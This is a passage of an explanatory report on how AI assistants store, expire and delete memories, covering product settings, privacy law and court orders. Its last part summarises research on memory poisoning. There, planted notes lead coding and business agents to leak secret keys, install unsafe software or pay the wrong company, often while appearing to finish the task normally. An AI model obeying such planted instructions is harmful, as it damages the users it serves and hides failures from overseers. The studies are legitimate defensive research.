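A derived memory can outlast its source because the system stores the two separately. In Atlas, for example, if a user has opted in to browser memories, OpenAI's servers summarise the pages they visit, filtering out things like bank details and medical records. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*, the company deletes the page contents immediately and the summaries within seven days. Before deleting the summaries, it uses them to update the browser memories, such as a note that the user is planning a trip to Big Sur. OpenAI gives no end date for these memories, though users can delete them by deleting the browsing history they came from.

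Similarly, ChatGPT's Meetings plugin deletes the audio but saves the notes. After a session with Copilot Vision, which lets Copilot see the user's screen or camera, Microsoft doesn't store the images but may save a transcript.

Deleting a recording or web page and keeping only a short note about it has privacy benefits, because the original usually reveals more than the note. But it also makes mistakes harder to detect. If the meeting notes record that a colleague agreed to a deadline and she remembers refusing, nobody can play back the audio to check.

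Claude's older daily memory summary dropped details from an expired chat at the next update, but Anthropic says entries in the newer topic files remain after their source chat expires. One entry may draw on several chats, so removing only the details from an expired chat would require a record of where each detail came from.

Microsoft 365 Copilot automatically removes details it has inferred from past chats soon after the last chat that mentions them, but it keeps saved memories.

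### Employers' deletion schedules

Many employers delete old records automatically, partly to limit what a thief or a lawsuit could expose. Microsoft 365 administrators can schedule these deletions in Purview, Microsoft's tool for managing company data, but Microsoft warns that the schedules don't apply to Copilot's memory. In Microsoft's example, a company deletes Copilot chats after three months, but Copilot's memories of users remain. Administrators have no separate setting for how long memories last.

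Suppose a law firm uses that schedule, and a lawyer mentions in January that she is advising a client on a secret merger. If Copilot saves this as a memory, the chat will be deleted in April but the memory will remain. The firm could search for the memory and delete it, but someone would have to know to look.

Anthropic's documentation is harder to interpret because it says Claude's memories follow the organisation's data retention policies, but also that an entry stays when its conversation expires. Perhaps each entry expires on its own schedule, but Anthropic doesn't explain this. It doesn't offer memory to organisations with custom data retention agreements, so some of the customers with the strictest requirements can't use it.

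OpenAI applies the workspace's schedule to files saved in the Library on its Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare plans. It doesn't say in the same document whether the schedule also covers memories.

### What temporary chat used to mean

When OpenAI began testing memory in February 2024, it offered temporary chat for conversations that didn't use memory. An early help page, OpenAI's *Temporary Chats on the ChatGPT macOS app*, called this a "blank slate", but ChatGPT still followed the user's custom instructions. If those included "I'm a nurse in Leeds", ChatGPT would have taken that into account in its answers.

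The personalised temporary chats that OpenAI added on 27 August 2026 can use existing memories, custom instructions and connected plugins. Unpersonalised temporary chats use none of these, so they are stricter than the original temporary chats. Neither kind adds anything to memory.

OpenAI said at the launch that temporary chats are unpersonalised by default. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT* (2026) confirmed this two days later and found the new menu on a free account in Germany, although OpenAI had announced it only for paid plans. OpenAI's current help page, *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, doesn't give the default. It says users can turn personalisation off before they start, which could suggest that it begins switched on. Users can't change the setting after the first message, so anyone who wants an answer unaffected by their history needs to check the menu before then.

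A personalised temporary chat suits someone planning a surprise party, who might want ChatGPT to know their partner's tastes but not to bring up the party in a later chat. Someone who wants a frank opinion of their business plan needs an unpersonalised one, so that what ChatGPT remembers about them doesn't influence the answer.

Gemini users with Personal Intelligence can turn it off for one chat, and Gemini then answers without using past chats or connected apps. But Google says Gemini can still save that chat and use it to personalise later ones. A user who wants to keep a subject out of Gemini's memory needs a temporary chat instead.

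### How temporary is it?

OpenAI can keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety reasons. Google keeps one for 72 hours, and Gemini can use only the last 24 hours of the conversation when it answers. For workplace plans, Anthropic says it deletes incognito chats within 30 days unless its systems have flagged them, but on its help page about memory it says it keeps them for at least 30 days. Both statements can be true only if deletion happens on day 30 exactly, so one of them is probably loosely worded. Anthropic's storage rules for personal plans give no period for incognito chats.

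Saving a temporary chat in ChatGPT removes its end date, and files from the chat may also go into the user's Library. If the user was using a custom version of ChatGPT that sends data to another company, that company can keep the data for longer than 30 days under its own policy.

Employers can access temporary chats at work. An organisation's Microsoft administrators can find them in Purview as they would normal chats, and Claude's incognito chats appear in the organisation owner's data exports. Eligible ChatGPT Enterprise customers can retrieve temporary chats for 30 days, even if they have set a different period for everything else.

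### Timers in developers' tools

Developers who build their own agents can get closer to real expiry, but they may have to write part of the code themselves. They often give stored items a time-to-live, a time limit after which software removes them.

AgentCore Memory, a service from Amazon's cloud division AWS, keeps raw exchanges, which AWS calls events, in short-term memory. It then extracts longer-lasting records from them, such as a customer's preferences. According to AWS's *class Memory (construct)*, developers can set events to expire after anything from 7 to 365 days, and the default is 90.

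The extracted records have no such timer. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Designing lifecycle policies for AgentCore memory*, a guide for developers, explains how to add one with a script that deletes every record older than a chosen lifetime. With a 60-day lifetime, a run on 1 June would delete every record created before 2 April.

The guide recommends keeping conversation summaries for 30 to 60 days and facts for 6 to 12 months, and says developers might set no limit for procedures the agent has learned. Its sample script, however, applies one lifetime to everything. Varying the lifetime by type of memory fits the evidence on usefulness better than Gemini's single timer does, since a summary of one conversation loses its value much sooner than a record of a food allergy.

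Until September 2026, a developer had to store an event before AgentCore could extract a lasting record from it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports direct ingestion to long-term memory* (2026) announced that developers could instead submit text and have the service create lasting records without storing the text as an event. This leaves less data to steal, but it also bypasses the only part of the system with a built-in expiry timer.

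AWS's defaults therefore let stored conversations expire but keep the facts drawn from them, much as the consumer products do. OpenAI's and Anthropic's developer tools also have short limits for some stored conversations, but those limits don't cover facts drawn from the conversations.

### An end date for one memory

If a user tells an assistant, "Remember until 1 March that I'm on crutches," the assistant might store the whole sentence. A good model reading it in April would ignore it, but the memory would not have expired, because the company would still be storing the text and the assistant could still misuse it.

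Some systems drop memories without the user acting. Microsoft says Copilot may discard older details from past chats as it learns what is most helpful to keep, and ChatGPT's profile of the user changes in a similar way. A note that the user is on crutches could disappear within months or remain for years. The user doesn't choose when, and neither Microsoft nor OpenAI promises a date.

Reviewers of test versions of iOS 27 found a setting for how long the new Siri keeps conversations. Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27* lists three choices: 30 days, one year and forever. The app doesn't save some short commands, such as setting a timer. Before the new Siri appeared, Apple had seemed likely to go further. Cult of Mac relayed a report by Bloomberg's Mark Gurman that Apple would limit both what Siri's memory could hold and for how long.

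Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts on everything* found that the setting starts on "Forever". Siri previously kept no visible history of the questions it answered. Apple has made expiry easy to find, but for users who never open the settings, less expires in Siri than in Gemini. Neither guide describes an end date for an individual fact.

A timer based on use might suit memories better than a fixed date. Google has one for avatars, the digital likenesses that users create by recording their face and voice. If someone doesn't use or open the recordings for three years, Google deletes them. A similar rule for memories, with a shorter period, would keep the memory of an allergy that affects the weekly shopping list and delete the memory of a cough that hasn't come up since winter. The AgentCore script deletes memories by creation date, so it would delete the allergy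 first if the user had mentioned it before the cough.

The experiments on over-personalisation found that memory systems retrieve memories even when none are relevant. If expiry depended on when a memory was last used, each needless retrieval would restart the expiry period, so the company would have to count only the retrievals that helped.

### One fact and its copies

Suppose the illustrator tells several assistants on 1 January 2027 that she plans to move to Bristol. Each one saves the fact in whatever ways it can. The move falls through, and she deletes the chats on 1 February. The middle column shows what would have happened under the default settings if she had left the chats alone.

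| Copy of the fact | If she does nothing | If she deletes the chat on 1 February |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: the chat | Stays | Leaves her history that day and OpenAI's systems by 3 March |
| ChatGPT: saved memory | Stays | Stays |
| Claude: the chat | No end date given | Leaves her history that day and Anthropic's storage by 3 March |
| Claude: topic file | No end date given | Stays |
| Claude: older daily summary | No end date given | Gone by 2 February |
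| Gemini: the chat | Google deletes it around 1 July 2028 | Leaves her view almost at once; no date given for storage |
| Gemini: insight from the chat | Should end some time after the chat | Should end; no date given |
| Gemini: instruction she asked it to save | Stays | Stays |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot: detail inferred from the chat | Copilot may drop it at any time | Gone by 8 February |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot: saved memory | Stays | Stays |

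Deleting the chats removes her own words from ChatGPT and Claude within about a month. But both assistants could still suggest Bristol schools in 2028, when she would have no chat to remind her why.

If she finds the saved memory in ChatGPT on 1 June and deletes it, OpenAI may keep a log of it until 1 July. If a reviewer had read her Gemini chat in January, Google could keep a copy until January 2030. If she had let Anthropic train on her chats, Anthropic could keep a copy without her name until early 2032, although it says it won't use a deleted chat to train future models.

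Documents and emails add more copies. According to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*, deleting the Gemini chat also deletes the checklist for her move that she created in it with Canvas, Gemini's editor. A checklist saved to ChatGPT's Library remains after the chat is deleted. If ChatGPT quoted a message from her estate agent, the quotation is deleted with the chat, according to OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*. The original message is still in her mailbox, where ChatGPT can find it again as long as the account stays connected.

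She could have avoided nearly all of this with a temporary chat. Google would have deleted its copy by 4 January and OpenAI by 31 January, and neither assistant would have added the move to its memory. But she would have had to choose that on New Year's Day, when she still expected to move and probably wanted the assistants to remember.

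## What pushes companies towards forgetting?

When her move to Bristol falls through, it's too late for the illustrator to use a temporary chat, but she can still turn to the law. The GDPR, which Britain kept in nearly the same form after leaving the EU, lets people demand that a company erase their personal data. It also limits how long the company may keep the data, even if nobody asks for erasure. Employers with strict legal duties add to the pressure because they avoid memory they can't control. These pressures have delayed some launches, changed a few default settings and kept memory out of some workplaces, but they haven't yet led the largest vendors to set an expiry date for each memory.

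### What the GDPR requires

Article 5 of the GDPR lets a company keep data that identifies someone only for as long as it needs the data for its purpose, so the time limit depends largely on how the company describes that purpose. If OpenAI stored the note "is planning to move to Bristol" to help the illustrator with her move, it would have no reason to keep the note after she dropped the plan. If it stored the note to personalise her answers, it could argue that it needs the note for as long as she uses ChatGPT. She could reply that Article 5 also requires purposes to be specific, and that "personalisation" covers almost anything. No court appears to have settled this for AI memory.

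The same article requires companies to take reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate data. This requirement helps most with mistakes a company could have noticed, and less with a change the user never mentioned, such as the illustrator's new job.

Article 17 gives her the right to erasure, which she can use when, for example, the company no longer needs the data or she withdraws the consent the company relied on. The company normally has a month to respond, plus two more if the request is complicated. The right applies to data about her wherever the company keeps it, so it should cover a derived memory as well as the original chat. Pressing "delete" on one chat isn't obviously a request to erase everything the assistant learned from it, which may be how vendors justify keeping the memory. That would be harder to justify if she asked them in writing to erase everything about Bristol.

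Article 25 requires that, by default, a company process only the data it needs for each purpose, and it explicitly applies this to how long the data is stored. Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months by default but also offers three months, so a regulator could ask why the shorter period isn't the default. Google might answer that people sometimes need an old chat, as the illustrator did when the tax office wrote to her. A saved memory with no end date is harder to defend, because the company hasn't chosen a period.

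The maximum fine for breaking Article 25 is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Articles 5 and 17, both figures double.

### Few penalties so far

No authority appears to have fined an AI company for keeping an assistant's memories too long. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million, but mainly because Luka lacked a valid legal basis for using people's data and had no effective age checks.

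In 2022 the French authority, CNIL, applied the storage rule outside AI when it fined the chat service Discord €800,000, partly for having no written policy on storage periods. CNIL found almost 2.5 million French accounts that nobody had used for more than three years. During the proceedings, Discord adopted a policy of deleting accounts after two years of inactivity.

Regulators could plausibly demand the same for the memories of people who have stopped using an assistant. Discord's case is less helpful to someone who uses ChatGPT every day and wants it to delete a two-year-old remark, because an inactivity timer would never start.

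### Spain's advice on agent memory

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, deals with the subject directly in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). According to Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection*, the AEPD was one of the first such authorities to focus specifically on agents.

The AEPD tells organisations to store only the minimum an agent needs and to avoid a "default memory" of unnecessary data. It recommends separate deletion deadlines for different categories of data. It suggests software that automatically removes unused or outdated entries and any passwords the agent no longer needs. These measures are close to the expiry that consumer assistants lack.

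Organisations should also consider separating memory by purpose, case and user. The AEPD describes a customer-service agent that stores every case in one shared memory. A customer could write prompts to draw out information about other customers or the employees who use the agent.

AEPD suggests turning persistent memory off for some work, either from the start or when the user chooses. An organisation could do this for a single risky step, which would also stop malicious instructions from surviving into later tasks. AEPD distinguishes this from telling the agent to ignore what it has stored. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option is closer to telling the agent to ignore something, because the source stays.

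AEPD calls activity logs a "shadow memory" that can expose people, but organisations also need logs to investigate mistakes and attacks. It therefore recommends that shared components, such as the language model, log the source and type of each request but not its content. Organisations can keep fuller records separately for each activity.

The guidance describes measures that organisations could adopt and leaves out people's use of agents at home. A Spanish employer could apply it to a work assistant, but it gives the illustrator no new rights over her own ChatGPT account.

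Even an employer may find the advice hard to follow with current products. Copilot has no expiry timer for memories, and Microsoft says its audit log doesn't record actions on them. Claude's audit log records when an owner turns memory on or off for the organisation, but not when a member edits a memory entry. If enough customers asked for the controls AEPD recommends, vendors would have a commercial reason to build them.

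### What American state laws add

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, but about twenty states have privacy laws that let residents request deletion. In California, a company has 45 days to respond and can extend that once, to 90 days. California also requires companies to disclose how long they intend to keep each category of personal information, or how they decide that. Companies there may not keep it longer than is reasonably necessary for the purpose they disclosed, which is fairly close to the GDPR's storage rule.

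California's deletion right covers information a company collected from the consumer, so a company might argue that it doesn't cover an assistant's inferences in synthesised memory. A user who writes that she has missed two rent payments can ask the company to delete that statement, but her right to delete the assistant's conclusion that she is bad with money is less clear. Virginia's law also covers data the company obtained about the consumer.

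Most assistants already have delete buttons, so these rights matter mainly when a button is missing or doesn't work. A user who finds that ChatGPT still mentions her diagnosis after she deleted it can make a legal request for its deletion. If the company ignores the request, she generally can't sue under these laws and has to rely on state officials to act.

### Did European law change the product or only the date?

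European users have often received memory later than everyone else. ChatGPT and Gemini handled the delay quite differently:

| Feature | Elsewhere | Europe | Starting setting in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's use of past chats, paid plans | April 2025 | May 2025 | Off |
| ChatGPT's lighter version, free plan | June 2025 | June 2025 | The user sees a prompt first |
| Gemini's automatic use of past chats | From August 2025 | From April 2026 in Britain | On |
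| Gemini's Personal Intelligence | January 2026 (beta) | Not available | – |

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's use of past chats on 10 April 2025, but not in the EU, Britain, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Gets Better at Remembering Info About You With Memory Improvements* (2025). When the feature reached Europe, it was off by default for paid users, and free users saw a prompt first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings longer term memory feature to free ChatGPT users* (2025). Apart from the delay, OpenAI changed the product for Europeans only by asking first, and it has not announced a shorter storage period for those who agreed.

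Google released the feature later in Europe than elsewhere, but still turned it on by default. Free users outside Europe began to get it in February 2026, as Li reported in *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users*. British users got it on 29 April, about eight and a half months after Google first announced the automatic version. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* describes it as on by default, and The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* reports the same for Europe. Europeans also got the tools for importing memories from rival assistants, which were unavailable there in March.

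PPC Land's *Gemini brings memories and chat import to UK users* (2026) objects that people who never check their settings will have memory switched on without doing anything. That matters because Google says, in privacy answers updated in October 2026, that it relies on users' consent for Memory under EU and UK law. The GDPR requires consent to be a clear affirmative act, and its preamble rules out silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes as consent.

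A setting that is on by default doesn't fit that definition, though Google may have added a prompt or changed the default since April. Google also lists the use of past conversations to give more relevant answers among its "legitimate interests", a legal basis that doesn't require consent. If consent is the only legal basis, a user who withdraws it can demand that Google erase the data, but Google may be able to keep the data if it has another basis.

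Some features still haven't reached Europe. Google excludes the European Economic Area, Switzerland, Britain and Nigeria from Personal Intelligence. *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July Google extended Gemini Spark, an agent that can book travel and make purchases, to more than 160 countries but left out the same four markets. On 3 December, *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait* (Simons, 2026) reported that Google was expanding the agent, renamed Gemini Tasks, to 184 more markets. Google said it was working on a European launch.

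Privacy law may not be the reason for all of these delays. Constantin notes that Google gave no reason for leaving Spark out of Europe, and that Apple blames the delay to its new Siri in the EU on the European Commission's demands that rival assistants have the same access to Apple's system as Siri has. But EU competition rules don't apply in Switzerland, Britain or Nigeria, so they can't fully explain Google's list either.

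OpenAI has also held back features in Europe that have little to do with memory. In July 2026 it launched a website builder, but users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain couldn't make their sites public. ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer tasks, launched the same day in every supported region. A European delay by itself is therefore weak evidence about memory law. OpenAI's decision to leave memory off in Europe is better evidence, because it changed what data-protection law regulates.

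Delays can also affect the controls people use to delete memories. Google officially launched Gemini's memory summary for adult subscribers in the United States in November 2026. By then, the memory itself had been available to British users for about six months. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* that the summary also worked on a free account outside the US, though only in a browser.

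### Customers who can't use memory

Organisations with strict legal duties have had a clearer effect on the products they use. HIPAA, the American health privacy law, requires a hospital to sign a "business associate agreement" with most software companies that handle its patients' records. The agreement legally obliges the company to protect those records. OpenAI says its agreement doesn't cover ChatGPT's improved memory, so the feature suits only staff who never handle patient records, such as those who write recruitment ads.

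Anthropic is stricter and doesn't offer Claude's memory to organisations with HIPAA, public-sector or custom data-retention agreements. Enterprise customers who manage their own encryption keys can't use Claude's search of past chats either, because the conversations are encrypted.

Suppose a doctor asks an assistant to draft a letter about a patient who is allergic to penicillin, and the assistant saves "allergic to penicillin" in the doctor's profile. The assistant could then mention the allergy by mistake in a letter about someone else. The hospital also has to protect that memory as patient information and be able to find it later. A search for the patient's name would find the chat but miss the memory, because the memory doesn't contain the name.

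Saved memories can also cause difficulty in a lawsuit. Microsoft lets administrators find Copilot's memories with eDiscovery, its tool for collecting evidence. If the law firm that deletes chats after three months is sued in its fifth month of using Copilot, the other side may be able to obtain a memory from the first month. The firm will no longer have the chat that could show what the lawyer actually said.

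Once the firm expects a lawsuit, however, it has to preserve relevant records. Copilot may automatically discard older details, and without an audit entry the firm may struggle to show what Copilot's memory once contained.

These customers need to know what the assistant has stored, keep it for a period they choose and prove when it was deleted, which doesn't necessarily require the shortest possible memory. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly responded by leaving memory off or withholding it. That protects patients and clients, but the customer gets no memory rather than memory that expires on schedule. If the companies later cover memory in their health agreements, they could do so without adding an expiry date.

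### Products sold on not remembering

A few companies advertise that they don't keep users' conversations. Proton, a Swiss company best known for encrypted email, launched an assistant called Lumo in July 2025. Proton promised to keep no logs of conversations and to encrypt saved chats so that it can't read them. Lumo also has a "ghost mode", in which a chat disappears when the user closes it. DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai passes questions to other companies' models without revealing the user's internet address, and stores recent chats on the user's device.

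Both products let people keep a history if they want one. Their main promise is that the company can't read it or use it for advertising. That doesn't address the illustrator's worry, because an encrypted note about Bristol can still be out of date.

Little public information exists on how many people use such products, but web traffic gives a rough upper limit. PPC Land cites figures from the analytics company Similarweb, published in January 2026, in which ChatGPT had 64.6% of visits to AI websites worldwide and Gemini had 22%. All other services, including Claude and Copilot, which also have memory, shared the remaining 13.4%. The figures leave out visits through phone apps. They also don't show how many people use ChatGPT for most things and something more private for a few sensitive questions.

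Forgetting sells better to businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic offer some developers "zero data retention", which means that, with limited exceptions, the company doesn't store the content of requests after answering them. The developer's own software can still store information about the user and supply it to the assistant. In 2025, zero data retention also protected those customers from a court order.

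### When a court forbids deletion

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had used its articles without permission. The newspaper and other publishers later argued that OpenAI was deleting chats that might show ChatGPT reproducing their work. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve, until further notice, all "output log data" that it would otherwise delete. The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

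The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as developers without a zero-retention agreement. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June.

OpenAI normally removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days. It would have had until 20 May to remove a chat deleted on 20 April 2025, so the order, which came a week before that deadline, could have stopped the removal. A chat deleted on 1 April should already have been gone. The order also covered temporary chats. The user would still have seen the chat disappear, but OpenAI had to store a separate copy for the case.

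OpenAI's general duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days, under an agreement the court approved on 9 October. OpenAI went back to its usual deletion periods, but it still had to retain what it had already saved under the order and keep preserving chats from accounts the publishers had identified.

The GDPR allows for some conflicts like this, because the right to erasure doesn't apply to data a company needs for legal claims. Companies normally follow their deletion timers, but they can't guarantee deletion because a court can interrupt it. The customers with zero-retention agreements were better protected because OpenAI had no stored conversations to preserve.

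The case also gave OpenAI a reason to store less. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026. A company that stored fewer conversations would have less to hand over, but it would have to shorten its storage periods before it expects a lawsuit. If it does so afterwards, its opponents can accuse it of destroying evidence.

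## What is lost for safety when assistants stop starting afresh?

Regulators and courts mostly treat stored conversations as a matter of privacy or evidence. Safety researchers worry that an agent that never starts afresh can carry a mistake, or a stranger's instruction, from one task into many later ones. Experiments show that this happens in test systems. It is much less certain that it poses a serious danger across millions of consumer accounts, and some objections to that claim are good.

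### From one missing reset to many small faults

The safety argument for starting afresh begins with Drexler's bounded AI services. An agent that loses its notes, access and instructions at the end of a job can gather only what that job requires, and any misunderstanding it has ends with the job.

Commercial memory removes that limit, and the companies present this as the benefit. Anthropic says that the context a user has built up over months is available as soon as they give Cowork a task. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends describing the persistence of each object separately, because an agent that keeps its notes doesn't necessarily keep its permissions. In practice, the main assistants now keep both unless the user intervenes.

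Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, argues that the persistence that makes an agent useful can also carry misalignment (behaviour that departs from what people want from the system) and corrupted records from one task to the next. Developers would then have to judge the safety of the whole continuing system, including its memory and permissions, not just its individual answers. His experiment, with tiny simulated controllers that lasted longer near food, doesn't test this claim, so it rests on reasoning. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that wrongly remembers that a risky tool worked well and uses it again where it doesn't fit.

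In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider a whole society rather than one agent. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and governments through many small shifts, without any AI seeking power, because individuals and institutions follow their own incentives. Their main concern is AI that replaces human work and decisions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress.

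Their argument applies to assistants' memories only if we also assume that the errors tend to go in the same direction. If an assistant wrongly notes that one user prefers trains and another prefers flying, the two mistakes roughly cancel out, but they add up if it tends to wrongly note that people prefer well-known brands. A shared bias of this kind is plausible because millions of accounts depend on a few models, and *KEEPER* (2026) cites research that found consistent errors across independent samples from language models. But nobody appears to have measured such a bias in the memories of a commercial assistant.

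### Ten sessions a week for two years

Suppose an assistant writes a harmful or biased note in 1% of sessions, and its user has ten sessions a week. The assistant then writes an average of 0.1 bad notes a week. If every note expires after 13 weeks, the expected number in memory rises to 0.1 × 13 = 1.3 and stays there. Without expiry, it reaches 0.1 × 104 = 10.4 after two years.

| Time since the first session | Expiry after 13 weeks | No expiry | No expiry, but 5% of bad notes corrected each week |
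|---|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 26 weeks | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 1 year | 1.3 | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| 2 years | 1.3 | 10.4 | 2.0 |

The first two columns of results assume that nobody corrects the notes. In the last column, the user or the software fixes just one bad note in 20 each week, and the number of bad notes levels off at about two. Expiry would then reduce it only to one. The case for expiry is therefore strongest for notes that nobody looks at.

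The calculation also assumes that the error rate stays constant, that all bad notes do equal harm, and that the assistant doesn't write an expired note again. The 1% rate is invented, and the 4% rate of unsupported memories in the study by Dash and colleagues can't replace it, because most of those memories probably did no harm. The rate might rise with use. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models rarely invent memories in normal use but do so more often over hundreds of consecutive updates.

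Even with expiry, an account would have a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of holding at least one bad note after the first 13 weeks. Across a million such users, about 1.3 million bad notes would remain in memory, compared with 10.4 million after two years without expiry. Expiry would also delete the useful notes that the assistant wrote in the other 99% of sessions.

### Errors that nobody planted

A memory system can distort a fact while summarising it. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-source memory systems on invented stories. One character built clockwork toys only when his motivation was at least eight out of ten. A system stored the toys and their link to his mood but not the threshold. When the researchers asked about a day when his motivation was five, the model's answer was that he might still tinker a little. The same kind of loss could turn "deathly allergic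 to peanuts" into "allergic to peanuts".

All four systems lost or altered important details when the story spread a rule over three separate sentences. Giving them a stronger model didn't generally help and sometimes made the results worse. Garg and colleagues designed the tests to provoke failures, so the results don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

An agent can then copy its own mistakes. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents, mostly running on the small model GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a network. When a new task resembled an old one, the agents tended to produce a similar answer, whether or not the old answer was right. The researchers compared different rules for what to store:

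| Agent's work | Success with nothing new stored | With everything stored | With only correct work stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 16.9% | 13.0% | 38.9% |
| Driving | 40.5% | 32.5% | 50.9% |
| Network attacks | 60.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |

To see how much the stored mistakes mattered, the researchers replaced the driving agent's retrieved answers with correct ones. Its performance improved immediately. When the agent stored everything, the gap between the two versions grew as it did more tasks, which suggests that the mistakes were compounding.

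Storing only correct work requires someone to know which work is correct. Xiong and colleagues used the known answers to simulate a careful human reviewer. When a language model reviewed the work instead, the driving agent succeeded in 37.0% of cases, which was worse than storing nothing new. A consumer assistant is usually closer to the second case, since few users grade its work.

Rewriting a memory may not remove an error either. *KEEPER* describes how a wrong claim can survive repeated rewriting, because each new version starts from the last. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that an outdated memory can still influence an answer even when the model recognises the newer one. Neither paper tested ChatGPT's background process, but both effects could occur in any profile that software keeps revising.

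### Instructions that somebody planted

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an assistant reads, such as a web page or an email. Without memory, the instructions stop working when the session ends. If the assistant saves them, they can affect later sessions unrelated to the original material.

Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bad Memory* with two programming agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which keep some of their memory in ordinary text files. The researchers put harmful notes directly into an invented user's files after finding it hard to make the agents write such notes themselves from untrusted material. The notes contained instructions to expose a secret key, install unsafe software or promote a particular credit card. The next table averages the results for these three behaviours. Its last column comes from a separate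 test in which an unrelated session came between two sessions on similar tasks.

| Model | Followed the note in a single session | Note still in memory after three sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30% | 97% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 73% |

Opus usually left a note in place even when it refused to follow it. With the credit card note, it typically pointed out the problem and asked whether to delete the lines. That is reasonable with someone else's files, but the note stays until the user answers. If the user later switches to a cheaper model, that model may follow the note.

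Haiku followed the planted note about the secret key in 60% of first sessions and 100% of later ones. Gadgil and colleagues explain that by the later sessions, Haiku's earlier work contained the harmful code, which made the instruction look normal. Deleting the note at that point would not have removed the code. The researchers ran only ten trials of each combination, so small differences mean little.

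*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tracks planted instructions from one session to the next in 288 invented business cases. In one case, an imported note contained an instruction to name a different company as the recipient of a repayment. After the researchers removed the note and started a new session, the agent wrote a complete expense summary with the wrong company. They tested two agents, Claude Code and OpenClaw, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

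Once an agent had stored an instruction from outside material, it followed the instruction in 59% to 76% of later tasks, depending on the combination. In 56% of cases on average, it also finished the legitimate task and showed no sign of trouble. A user who checked only whether the work looked complete would have missed the problem.

The researchers had asked the agents to adopt a working convention during the first session, which made storage more likely, so these figures don't show how often a stray email would get into memory. A separate test with the newer Claude Haiku 5.5 comes closer to measuring that. A picture on a seller's test web page contained a request to remember to rank that seller first. The agent stored the request in 52.5% of cases and ranked the seller first in 40% of later sessions, compared with 2.5% when the picture contained no such request. The results of *Bad Memory*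 therefore don't rule out untrusted material getting into memory.

Ordinary use removed planted instructions only slowly. Wang, Feng and colleagues ran up to four unrelated sessions between planting an instruction and testing it. When Claude Code had stored the instruction, the rate at which it obeyed fell from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini. Someone with ten sessions a week would get through four in less than three days, so the test can't show what would happen after 13 weeks.

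### Does starting afresh fix it?

The nearest thing to a test of a reset comes from Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. Their agents did simulated tasks such as online shopping, and wrote themselves guidance based on earlier attempts. One version threw the guidance away after each task, while the other stored it for later. Discarding it worked better in all four comparisons:

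| Model and test | Success when guidance is discarded | When guidance is stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

This was only a partial reset, because both versions kept records of what they had done and how it turned out. ReAct, a standard design that resets completely between tasks, averaged about 41% across nine settings, compared with 60% for the agent that discarded only its guidance and 49% for one that kept both records and guidance.

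The best design therefore kept the source and discarded the derived memory, whereas consumer assistants often delete an old chat or recording and keep the note they made from it. The experiment suggests that an original record is a better basis for future work than an old conclusion drawn from it, though it measured success at tasks, not safety. A company would also have privacy reasons not to keep every original.

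Keeping the record can also bring back a bad rule. If an agent acts on the rule, the mistake becomes part of the record, and the agent may later infer the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call this error reproduction. They found that rules descended from apparently harmful ones were more often harmful themselves, but they couldn't show that one caused the other. Even after the illustrator deletes the note that she is self-employed, the assistant might infer it again if it can still read three budgets it prepared on that assumption.

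Removing a bad memory also leaves the agent without information it needs. Letting a false record expire can stop an agent from paying the wrong company, but the agent still has to find out which company to pay. In 150 cases in *StateWise* (2026), an agent scored 80.7% when one crucial record was correct and 45.3% when the researchers removed it, only a modest improvement on leaving a false record in place.

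### Reasons to doubt the larger argument

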